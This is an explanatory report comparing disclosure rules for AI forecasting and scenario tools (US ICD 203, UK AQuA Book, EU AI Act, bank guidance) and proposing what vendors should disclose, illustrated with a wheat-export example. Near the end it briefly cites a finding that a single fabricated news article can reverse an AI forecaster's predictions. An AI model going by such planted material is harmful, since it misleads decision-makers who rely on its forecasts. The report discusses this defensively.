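The standard closest to a minister's needs is Intelligence Community Directive 203, the source of the American probability scale described earlier. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. It reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *IC Analytic Standards*.

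Suppose an agency reports that a large grain exporter is likely to ban exports. Under the directive, the report should name its sources and methods and say how good they are. It should separate what the agency knows from what its analysts assume, and explain how the judgment would change if an assumption, such as a normal harvest, were wrong. It should also cover plausible alternatives, list signs that would change the forecast, and state whether the judgment differs from the agency's last one.

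The agencies have to follow the directive, but its wording gives them some freedom. Every report "shall" be consistent with the standards, applied in a way that suits its purpose and deadline. For most of the individual disclosures, the wording is only "should". "Must" appears mainly in the rules on which probability terms to use and against combining confidence and likelihood in one sentence. ODNI doesn't define "high confidence", and agencies have used such terms inconsistently.

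Under the directive, analysts should make accurate judgments and word them clearly enough for someone to check later, but they don't have to tell readers how often their earlier forecasts came true. A reader can therefore learn a lot about the evidence for one forecast without learning how well calibrated the agency's forecasts are.

The U.S. Intelligence Community states that ODNI evaluates hundreds of reports and sends the results to Congress every year, but it gives no compliance figures. To test whether such evaluations are reliable, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues (2019) had 15 people score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria from the directive. Individual scores were unreliable, so one reviewer's verdict that a report meets the standard is weak evidence that it does. The team recommended using at least three raters.

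The directive applies to an agency's reports whatever tools its analysts used, so an agency that includes an AI forecast should describe the forecast's source. The directive doesn't bind the company that sold the forecast.

### British government models

The nearest British equivalent is *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for government analysts. It covers every type of analysis, including work by AI, so it presumably covers scenarios as well as forecasts. In the guidance, "shall" marks a requirement, while "should" means that analysts comply or explain why not.

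Few of the disclosures are strict requirements. Someone other than the analyst must check the work, the analyst must describe any limits on its use, and all analysis must have user documentation, which should cover the methods considered, the checks performed and how long the analysis will remain valid. Analysts should also keep a log of assumptions that records how reliable each one is, how much it affects the result, who made it and who approved it. For the earlier wheat forecast, a log would record who guessed the 10% chance of an export ban and how much the final 25% depended on it.

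Guidance from the Government Analysis Function defines black box models as those whose workings users can't see or easily understand, and it includes most AI models and the secret models of outside companies. Experts need to check these models' outputs more, and departments should keep reviewing the models because they can become less accurate when new data differ from the data they were trained on. A department that hires a contractor remains accountable for meeting the guidance's requirements, so it can't use a vendor's trade secrets to excuse missing documentation and has to secure the information in the contract.

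Under the rules, the person checking an analysis should confirm that it handles uncertainty adequately. But the rules make advice on how uncertainty affects the results optional, listing it among the documents that "may" accompany the finished analysis.

The book supports the UK government's *Government functional standard GovS 010*, which also mixes mandatory and advisory elements. Both are internal management rules, not statutes. Their one form of public disclosure is a list of a department's most important models, which the department should publish at least once a year. A department can leave a model off for reasons such as national security, or because people might change their behaviour if they knew about it. A grain ministry could plausibly use the second reason if it feared that traders would start hoarding.

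These checks can fail. The Department for Education's quality assurance didn't detect an error in its calculation of school funding for 2024–25. The department then published an independent review of the error, which the Government Analysis Function presents as an example of openness. The Function gives no figures on how often departments follow the book's guidance.

### Checklists for published models

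Researchers have written more detailed checklists for scientific papers. EPIFORGE 2020, which Simon Pollett and colleagues published in 2021, lists 19 items to report for epidemic forecasts. Researchers following it should describe their data, assumptions and methods, publish the data and code or explain why they can't, and explain the uncertainty in plain language.

Two of its other items would be especially useful for AI forecasters. Researchers should state whether they made the forecasts in real time or afterwards, which would reveal a backtest. They should also compare the forecasts' accuracy with a benchmark where possible. A vendor that followed this second item might have to show whether its system beats the market price.

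TRIPOD+AI (2024), by Gary Collins and colleagues, is a 27-item checklist for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health, such as the chance of a heart attack within ten years. Researchers report where their data came from, how well the model performed and how much expertise its users need. A companion checklist from 2025, TRIPOD-LLM, covers language models in medicine and adds the model's version, the last date of its training data and details of the prompts. It comes closer than the other checklists to covering AI forecasters, but it applies only to health research.

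*Model cards*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents that developers supply with a machine-learning model. A card gives the model's version, intended uses, training data, test results and known weaknesses. Even a complete card for a language model would leave out much of what someone buying a forecast needs to know, because it wouldn't describe the search tools and corrections that a forecasting company adds.

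None of these checklists has legal force, and researchers often leave items out. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 papers on medical prediction models built with machine learning. The median paper reported only 39% of the items in the original TRIPOD checklist. That version was written mainly for simpler statistical models, which explains some of the gaps. Still, only about 6% of the papers fully reported their model's performance.

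Kristen Nixon and colleagues (2022) reviewed 136 papers that modelled COVID-19 in the United States. A quarter didn't evaluate the model's performance, half didn't express uncertainty, and 36% didn't state any limitations. Many of these papers came out before the EPIFORGE checklist, so the figures are evidence that it was needed but don't measure its effect. Model cards have similar gaps. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face and found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those that developers filled in least often.

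A modeller can complete a disclosure checklist without showing how much a result depends on uncertain assumptions. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, a 2020 manifesto in *Nature* by Andrea Saltelli and 21 colleagues, calls on modellers to vary all of these assumptions at once and report how much the result changes. When some of the group did this for forecasts of irrigated farmland, the estimates varied more than fivefold.

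The manifesto also calls on experts to state what they can't quantify and to admit when a question has no numerical answer. For the wheat forecast, the analyst would tell the minister that the 25% leaves out any disruption the analyst hasn't thought of. A language model has no list of parameters to vary, but a vendor could rerun it with different evidence and report how much the probability changes.

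### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes software that infers how to generate predictions, so it covers AI forecasters. But the detailed duties in Articles 13 and 14 apply only to systems the act classes as high-risk.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give users instructions. These must state the system's purpose, the accuracy users can expect, how the provider measured it, and any known circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe any changes the provider has planned in advance and, where appropriate, include information about the data. For a forecasting system, the instructions might give a Brier score and warn that accuracy falls during a crisis. The article doesn't require a range around each forecast or evidence of calibration.

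Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness may not be enough, since people in the event-planning experiment described earlier failed to notice a missing step even after reading that AI systems can make mistakes.

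These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the fields listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

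Article 50 covers many more systems, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect, though systems on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Neither the mark nor the disclosure has to indicate how accurate a forecast is.

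### Would the AI Act cover a ministry's scenario tool?

Suppose an agriculture ministry buys a tool built on a language model. Each month the tool gives a probability that wheat will trade above €300 and writes scenarios of a grain shortage. The minister uses this output to decide how much grain to store. The table compares this use with the fields in Annex III.

| Field | Main uses listed | Does it cover the grain tool? |
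|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for traffic, digital networks, water, gas, heating and electricity | No. Food isn't listed, and a planning forecast isn't a safety component |
| Essential services | Deciding who gets public benefits, credit or insurance; handling emergency calls | No, unless it also decides who gets food aid |
| Migration | Assessing individual travellers and applications | No, even if a scenario predicts refugee numbers |
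| Law enforcement | Assessing individual suspects, victims and evidence | No, even if a scenario predicts food riots |
| Justice and democracy | Helping courts decide cases; influencing votes | No |
| Biometrics, education and employment | Identifying, admitting, grading or hiring people | No |

The tool therefore isn't high-risk, and Articles 13 and 14 don't apply to it. Most of the list concerns either decisions about individuals or equipment whose failure could injure people. A grain forecast could affect millions of people through a single policy, but it doesn't assess any of them individually.

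Small changes to the tool could alter this answer. If the ministry also used it to choose which households get food vouchers, it would fall under essential services. Providers can claim an exemption for systems that don't materially influence a decision, but not for systems that profile people, and ranking households would probably count as profiling.

A similar tool at an energy ministry would be a closer case. In 2026, the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component to parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that controls the gas supply could meet this definition, but a forecast of next winter's gas demand probably wouldn't.

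The European Commission can add uses to Annex III of the EU AI Act only within the existing fields, so covering policy forecasts in general would require new legislation. The act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which would exempt many geopolitical forecasters.

Some lighter duties apply to the grain tool. Its vendor must mark the scenarios as AI-generated. The ministry must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but since the Omnibus it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The language model's provider must give the vendor information about the model's capabilities and limits, but the vendor doesn't have to pass this on.

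Article 50 also doesn't require the ministry to tell its own minister that AI wrote a scenario, because an internal briefing isn't published. If an official pasted the text into a briefing, any hidden mark would be lost, and the minister would have no way of knowing that AI wrote it.

### Britain's public register and America's banks

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. The government made the standard mandatory in 2024 through policy rather than law. Each record describes the tool's data, model version and performance, and how officials use and review its output.

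A British version of the grain tool might need a record if the size of the reserve depended heavily on it. The record would describe the tool in general, but not the evidence behind this month's 25% figure.

Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025. That figure is almost two years old, and we can't calculate a compliance rate from it because nobody knows how many tools should have had a record. It still seems very low for the whole of central government.

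American banks have long had the most developed guidance on checking models before relying on them. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 version with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It recommends that a bank assess and document a model's design, assumptions and data, normally validate the model before first using it, and compare its predictions with outcomes. A bank that buys a model from a vendor should learn about its design, development data and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. This information is for the bank's own use, not for customers or the public.

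The guidance isn't enforceable, and the Federal Reserve states that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's use of a statistical model to forecast wheat prices, but not the use of a language model for the same forecast. Banks are still expected to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools themselves. Another of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use generative AI.

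### How the rules compare

In the table, "partly" means a rule covers an item only in some cases or in a limited form. An item marked "yes" may be recommended rather than required.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Data | Method | Version | Validation | Uncertainty | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | US intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| AQuA Book | UK departments, mostly "comply or explain" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
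| EPIFORGE 2020 | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Model cards | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| AI Act, Articles 13–14 | Providers of high-risk AI, from December 2027 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and publishers of AI text | No | No | No | No | No | No |
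| UK transparency standard | UK central government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| US bank guidance | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The AQuA Book covers the most items. It is also the only one of these rules that is binding and clearly applies to a language model's forecast in an ordinary ministry. But it binds only British officials, who have to get the information from the vendor themselves.

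The rules differ most in substance on uncertainty. Directive 203 concerns uncertainty about a particular judgment, such as whether an exporter will ban exports, whereas TRIPOD+AI mainly concerns the margin of error on a model's measured accuracy. A vendor could report that margin exactly without telling the buyer how far to trust this month's forecast of 25%.

### What no rule requires for language-model forecasts

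Medical reporting checklists already require some of the missing information. TRIPOD-LLM requires researchers to report the date a model's training data ends, and EPIFORGE requires them to separate real-time forecasts from retrospective ones. Both would help a buyer judge whether a vendor's record comes from a backtest in which the answers had leaked to the model. But a company that forecasts elections or grain prices has no reason to follow these checklists unless a customer insists.

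Other items appear in none of these rules, although each can change a forecast or how much it is worth:

- the number of runs behind a probability, and how far their answers differed
- the probability before any statistical correction, and the formula used to correct it
- whether the system saw a market price or betting odds for the same event
- what the vendor did to keep later information out of its backtests
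- how strongly the errors of the models in a panel are correlated
- whether the vendor adjusts its forecasts for how it expects readers to react.

A general duty to describe the method could cover several of these. But a vendor could claim to comply by saying only which language model it uses and that it searches the news. That would leave out most of what a system like Bridgewater's does.

Most of the rules were designed for models that produce numbers, so they require even less disclosure for AI-written scenarios. The main exception is Directive 203, under which analysts who describe possible futures should address matters such as each one's assumptions and likelihood, and identify signs that would make it seem more or less likely. No rule requires a vendor to disclose how many scenarios its system wrote, or who chose the ones given to decision-makers.

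## What should decision-makers be told before they rely on an AI forecast or scenario?

The most useful thing a vendor can tell decision-makers is how often past events happened when its system gave them about the same probability as the current forecast. Most other information worth disclosing helps decision-makers judge whether that record applies to this forecast. Scenarios have no such record, so their authors should explain how they chose which scenarios to include and which parts they made up.

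Nobody seems to have tested whether people who receive the whole list make better decisions. Each item is on the list because it would reveal a particular kind of failure.

### A bare forecast and a disclosed one

Suppose a flour company that buys its wheat from one exporting country receives this forecast from an AI vendor on 2 November 2026: "There is a 25% chance that the country will restrict wheat exports this winter. A dry autumn and rising bread prices increase the risk, but state reserves are full."

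The vendor could instead have sent this:

| Item | Disclosed version |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the government ban all commercial wheat exports for at least 30 days, starting by 28 February 2027? The official gazette decides. Quotas and taxes don't count |
| Model and version | The vendor's system, version 4, and the exact language model behind it, both unchanged since March 2026 |
| Dates | Training data ends in January 2026; last search on 2 November 2026 |
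| Sources | 38 news articles. The system could not open the customs service's website |
| Market prices and expert forecasts | Saw wheat futures prices; found no market or expert forecast on a ban |
| Method | Nine runs, from 16% to 34%. The vendor reports the middle one, without a statistical correction |
| Base rate | Bans began in this period in two of the past 20 years (10%) |
| Main assumptions | The dry autumn doubles the odds, rising bread prices double them again, and full reserves cut them by a quarter |
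| What would change it | If the state sold off its reserves, the forecast would rise to 31% |
| Live record | Of 200 trade-policy events given 20–30%, 24 happened (12%) |
| Backtest | Of 400 past events given 20–30%, 104 happened (26%) |
| Human edits | An editor shortened the explanation and left the number alone |
| Producer's interests | The vendor's owner trades wheat futures |

### How the record changes the decision

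The flour company would lose €10 million if the country banned exports. It can avoid that loss by paying €2 million now to reserve wheat elsewhere. If p is the chance of a ban, the company's average loss without protection is p × €10 million, so protection is worth buying when:

p > 2 / 10 = 20%

The bare forecast is 25%. At that probability, going unprotected would cost €2.5 million on average, so the company pays the €2 million for protection. But events that this system forecast at about 25% happened only 12% of the time. At 12%, going unprotected would cost €1.2 million on average, so buying protection costs the company €0.8 million more than going without it.

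The record of 200 past forecasts is long enough to support that conclusion. If the events were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 12% runs from about 8% to 17%, entirely below the threshold. Three events in 25 forecasts would also be 12%, but the interval would run from about 4% to 30%, which is too wide to settle the decision.

When a buyer asks for a vendor's record on similar questions, that record is often short. Nel drew 300 questions from a prediction market but had only one to four in some categories. A vendor with few similar questions should say so and add its record on a broader group. The broader record is weaker evidence, because calibration can vary by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested models that are now old and found that some were well calibrated on politics, while others did worse on entertainment and technology.

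The vendor should also define "similar" before it sees the results. Otherwise it could change the topics or the band of probabilities until the frequency looked right.

Adding the backtest to the live record would have reversed the decision, because the combined record contains 128 events out of 600, or 21%, just above the threshold. The backtest may look better only because the answers had leaked into it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* flagged 27% of its 568 test questions as likely leaks because all three models gave the correct answer a probability above 95%. Some of those questions may simply have been easy, but a buyer can't distinguish easy questions from leaked ones using a vendor's total.

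The company still has to judge whether this ban is like the vendor's other trade questions, because replacing 25% with 12% assumes that it is. If a €10 million loss would bankrupt the company, its threshold for buying protection should be lower than 20%.

### The question and the system

The bare forecast doesn't define "restrict". Suppose the country had imposed either a ban or a quota in six of the past 20 winters. The base rate would then be 30% instead of 10%, and the same adjustments would give 56%. A company that a quota would also hurt needs the forecast that covers both bans and quotas.

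Real forecasting questions can also be ambiguous or hard to settle. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. The human superforecaster gave a range of 5–10% because the wording was ambiguous. FutureSearch's system also reported that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so a halving might be impossible to verify. If it is, the forecast can't be scored or added to a forecaster's track record.

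Decision-makers should be told the model's version so they can check whether the track record belongs to the system that made the forecast. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) asks researchers to disclose a language model's name, exact version, settings and any further training. It also reports that leading journals' disclosure rules haven't closed the gaps in reporting. A forecasting vendor should also list changes to its search tools and corrections.

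The end date of the training data helps a buyer judge whether the model could have already seen the outcomes it was tested on, and the search date shows whether the forecast is stale. If the government announced a ban on 3 November, this forecast would not account for it.

### The evidence and the arithmetic

A list of sources is more useful if it includes what the system looked for and couldn't read. De Neufville writes that AI agents can't open some web pages that people can, particularly pages that rely on JavaScript. Here the system couldn't read the customs service's page, which might have shown that exports were already slowing, but the buyer can look at it herself.

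The sources the system did read may be wrong or repetitive. Thirty-eight articles could all come from one news agency's report. *LEAP* (2026) introduces a forecasting method that shows how much each piece of evidence contributed, but cautions that showing this doesn't correct sources that are incomplete, biased or out of date.

The line on market prices shows whether the forecast might largely repeat a number the buyer could get for free. That isn't a concern here, because the system found no market on a ban.

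The base rate and assumptions in the table follow a method from Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*. Their system, AuditForecast, starts with a base probability, preferably from a quantitative model. It then multiplies the odds by one number for each development that the base probability leaves out. A base rate of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, so:

final odds = 1/9 × 2 × 2 × 0.75 = 1/3, which is a probability of 25%

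Writing out the calculation shows a weakness in the forecast. Multiplying the odds is valid only if the developments are separate pieces of evidence. If bread prices are rising because of the dry autumn, the vendor has counted the drought twice. Doubling the odds only once gives 1/6, a forecast of 14%, which is too low to justify buying protection. The bare version mentions the same drought and bread prices, but a reader can't tell how much each one added.

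Showing the arithmetic needn't make forecasts worse. AuditForecast's developers report that, with GPT-5.4, it had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.123 on Polymarket questions that settled in April and May 2026. They report scores of 0.134 for an ordinary search agent using the same model and 0.149 for the market price.

Cao and colleagues could also check each multiplier afterwards, which would have been impossible if the forecasts had given only a number and a paragraph of prose. They had a language model compare the multipliers in share-price forecasts with what happened. It rated 73% of them as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. When the size was wrong, the system had usually overstated the effect. The system also missed some developments despite having information about them. In forecasts for 22 April 2026, it accounted for news about a ceasefire with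 Iran only about half the time, although that news was driving the market and had often appeared in its own search summaries. The judging model had access to the outcomes, so hindsight may have influenced its verdicts.

To explain a number, the vendor has to disclose the inputs as well as the general method. For share-price ranges, 92% of AuditForecast's base probabilities came from the same type of formula, but different runs used different measures of how much the price moves.

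De Neufville argues that decision-makers can do little with a single probability, because they also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less likely. The line on state reserves provides that kind of information, so the company can reconsider as soon as the government starts selling its grain, instead of waiting for next month's forecast.

### Edits and interests

If an analyst at the vendor had raised the system's estimate from 18% to 25%, the system's track record would no longer apply to the forecast. The buyer would need the track record of forecasts that this analyst had edited. The vendor should therefore keep the original number, the edited number and the reason for the change.

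Some forecasting companies also trade on their predictions. Astral Codex Ten reports that one founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. A vendor that risks its own money has a good reason to be accurate, but it may also have a reason to hold back its best forecasts or publish them only after it has traded. If the vendor's owner in the example had already bought wheat futures, it would profit when alarmed customers bought wheat and pushed up the price. This doesn't show that the 25% is wrong, but it gives the company a reason to check the number against another source.

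### What to add for scenarios

Decision-makers should be told whether a scenario is meant to imply any probability, and a label alone may not be enough. In February 2026 Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* described an economy wrecked by AI, in the form of a memo from June 2028. Its opening labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction", but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, still wrote that Citrini "predicts" a bloodbath in private credit. People wrote the Citrini scenario, but one written by AI could cause the same confusion.

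Investors seem to have reacted as well. The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) reports that software and payment shares fell, and that IBM's shares had their worst day since 2000. The scenario probably wasn't the only cause, since the AI company Anthropic had just announced that its tools could handle Cobol, an old programming language central to part of IBM's business. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Krugman found it puzzling that an essay with no new facts could unsettle markets.

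The label also didn't help readers decide how seriously to take the story, but a list of the assumptions it depended on could have. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, objected that replacing office workers on such a scale would take far more computing power, which would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. If the list had included "computing stays cheap", readers could have judged that assumption for themselves.

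Outside experts can provide another check when nobody can score a scenario. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* describes a poll, prompted by Citrini's scenario, that asked economists whether an AI productivity boom would lower the share prices of firms with many white-collar workers. Weighted by the economists' confidence, 61% of the answers were "uncertain", 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. A minister who saw those figures beside the scenario would know that most of the experts had neither endorsed nor rejected it.

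Readers also need to know how the scenarios were chosen. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, workshops often pick the two most uncertain drivers of change and combine them into four stories. An IBM planning tool instead scores possible sequences of events by estimated likelihood before grouping them into scenarios, so likelihood affects the scenarios even if they have no probabilities attached. The number of possible futures can be huge. Six countries form 15 pairs, and if each pair is either at war or at peace, there are 32,768 combinations. An AI vendor should say how many scenarios its system drafted, how many were discarded, and who or what made the choice.

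The scenarios left out of a set can matter as much as those included. Abdelwahed and colleagues' simplified version of Shell's oil exercise has four possible outcomes, and they explore two. One of the two they omit, a united oil cartel and a peaceful region, was close to what Shell's planners expected at the time if nothing disturbed current trends. Omitting it may be sensible in an exercise meant to challenge expectations, but a reader who thought the set was complete would overlook the most ordinary future.

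Finally, decision-makers should be told which statements have a source and which were invented. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) describes a project in which the two are fairly easy to separate. Researchers used machine learning to find themes in thousands of papers on governing the high seas, then built scenarios on those themes and wrote them up as short science-fiction stories. Only the themes have sources. In a scenario about grain, "The country banned exports twice in the past 20 years" needs a source, while "Riots spread through the capital" should be labelled as invented by the system. Without the labels, the real history makes the riots seem better documented than they are.

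### Advice that nobody can score

A scenario for 2045 may end with a recommendation, such as building grain silos instead of signing long-term supply contracts. By the time anyone knows which was better, it will be too late to score the system that gave the advice. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes testing how well such advice holds up when the question changes. The paper uses *epistemic warrant* to mean the range of circumstances in which a recommendation has support.

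Their tests run in order, and the first one in which the model changes its answer decides the category. The silo examples are invented.

| Test | Example | Category if the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question | "Silos or contracts?", ten more times | No warrant |
| Change only the wording | "Contracts or silos?" | No warrant |
| Make the situation more specific | The same choice in a humid climate, where stored grain spoils | Conditional warrant |
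| Broaden or shift the situation | The same choice for rice | Basic warrant |

Advice that passes every test is well supported. A result that depends on conditions may be the most useful to a minister, because she learns from it what she needs to find out. If the advice changes for humid climates, for example, she should ask how humid the planned sites are.

Vardi and Sedoc asked seven language models for recommendations on 100 everyday and professional choices. Depending on the model, between 25 and 81 of the recommendations were unwarranted. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which ones were warranted. Two models said they were 100% sure whether a musician should sell out a 100-seat venue or sell 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their answer when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

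It is harder to show that the categories measure what they are meant to. On 40 further questions that experts had sorted in advance, the best model's results matched the experts' category 60% of the time. For six of the seven models, people agreed more on choices where the advice had more warrant (correlations of 0.37 to 0.59). But agreement isn't the same as being right, since people split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train is more energy-efficient per person, which is mostly a factual question.

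A model that never changed its answers would receive strong warrant for all of them, including the wrong ones. The tests also cover only choices between two options, so they could apply to "silos or contracts" but not to a 25% forecast. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge both limits, and they leave open how decision-makers should use the results. For now, a minister can use a failed test as a reason to doubt the advice, but shouldn't treat a pass as proof that it is good.

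### Objections

One objection is that nobody will read all this. FutureSearch's forecast about colds came with 212 sources, and spending two minutes on each would take about seven hours. More detail can also do harm. In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, people who saw a model's formula were worse at catching its largest errors.

A vendor can deal with this by disclosing in layers. The first layer would give, in a few lines, the exact question, the probability, the track record of live forecasts at that probability and the most important assumption. The official's advisers would also get the full table, and auditors would have access to the complete log of searches, runs and edits. The flour company's decision depended on one line of the table, so that line has to be in the first layer. Layering seems sensible, but there don't seem to be any experiments that compare it with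 full disclosure for AI forecasts.

Vendors can disclose much of the list, including the question, the base rate, the live record and the owner's investments, without revealing how a system works. Vardi and Sedoc's tests require only that the tester can ask the system questions. Prompts and search methods are more sensitive, and a vendor may object that disclosing them would give away trade secrets, but it could show them to an auditor in confidence. Customers have secrets too, since a hedge fund's list of questions would reveal what it plans to trade. To protect them, a scorer could publish only totals, or wait until the questions are no longer sensitive.

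More worryingly, vendors might use disclosure to avoid blame. A vendor could put the 12% on page 40, sell the forecast as 25%, and tell the flour company afterwards that it had been warned. General warnings make this easy. Both Cao and colleagues and *LEAP* advise readers to treat AI forecasts as decision support. That is good advice, but a vendor could print it under every forecast, so it wouldn't help a buyer tell good ones from bad. A contract could make the vendor liable if its stated record is false. The buyer could also require the official who uses the forecast to write down which record she relied on. No experiment on AI forecasts has tested either measure.

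The last objection, that an accurate system doesn't need to disclose how it works, is mostly right for short, repeated questions. If events given a 25% chance happened 25% of the time over a thousand live questions, a buyer could skip much of the table. But average accuracy can hide a serious failure. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found that a single fake news article could reverse many of a system's forecasts while its average accuracy barely changed. A buyer who could see the sources would at least have a chance of noticing that the forecast depended on one unfamiliar report. Accuracy also can't replace disclosure for a 2045 scenario, because it can't be measured yet.

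Someone other than the vendor should calculate an AI forecaster's track record. The vendor would send every forecast to an outside scorer before the outcome is known, so it couldn't quietly drop the failures. The scorer would group the questions by rules set in advance and publish the results beside the base rate and any market price. It would also have to start a new record whenever the vendor changed its system. ForecastBench and Metaculus already score AI forecasters on their own questions, but those results may not carry over to the questions customers ask privately.

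It is unknown whether independent scores would lead officials to make better decisions. A ministry could test this on a small scale without waiting for an outside body. It could require its vendor to date and store each forecast, then have its own statisticians tally how the forecasts turned out every quarter.
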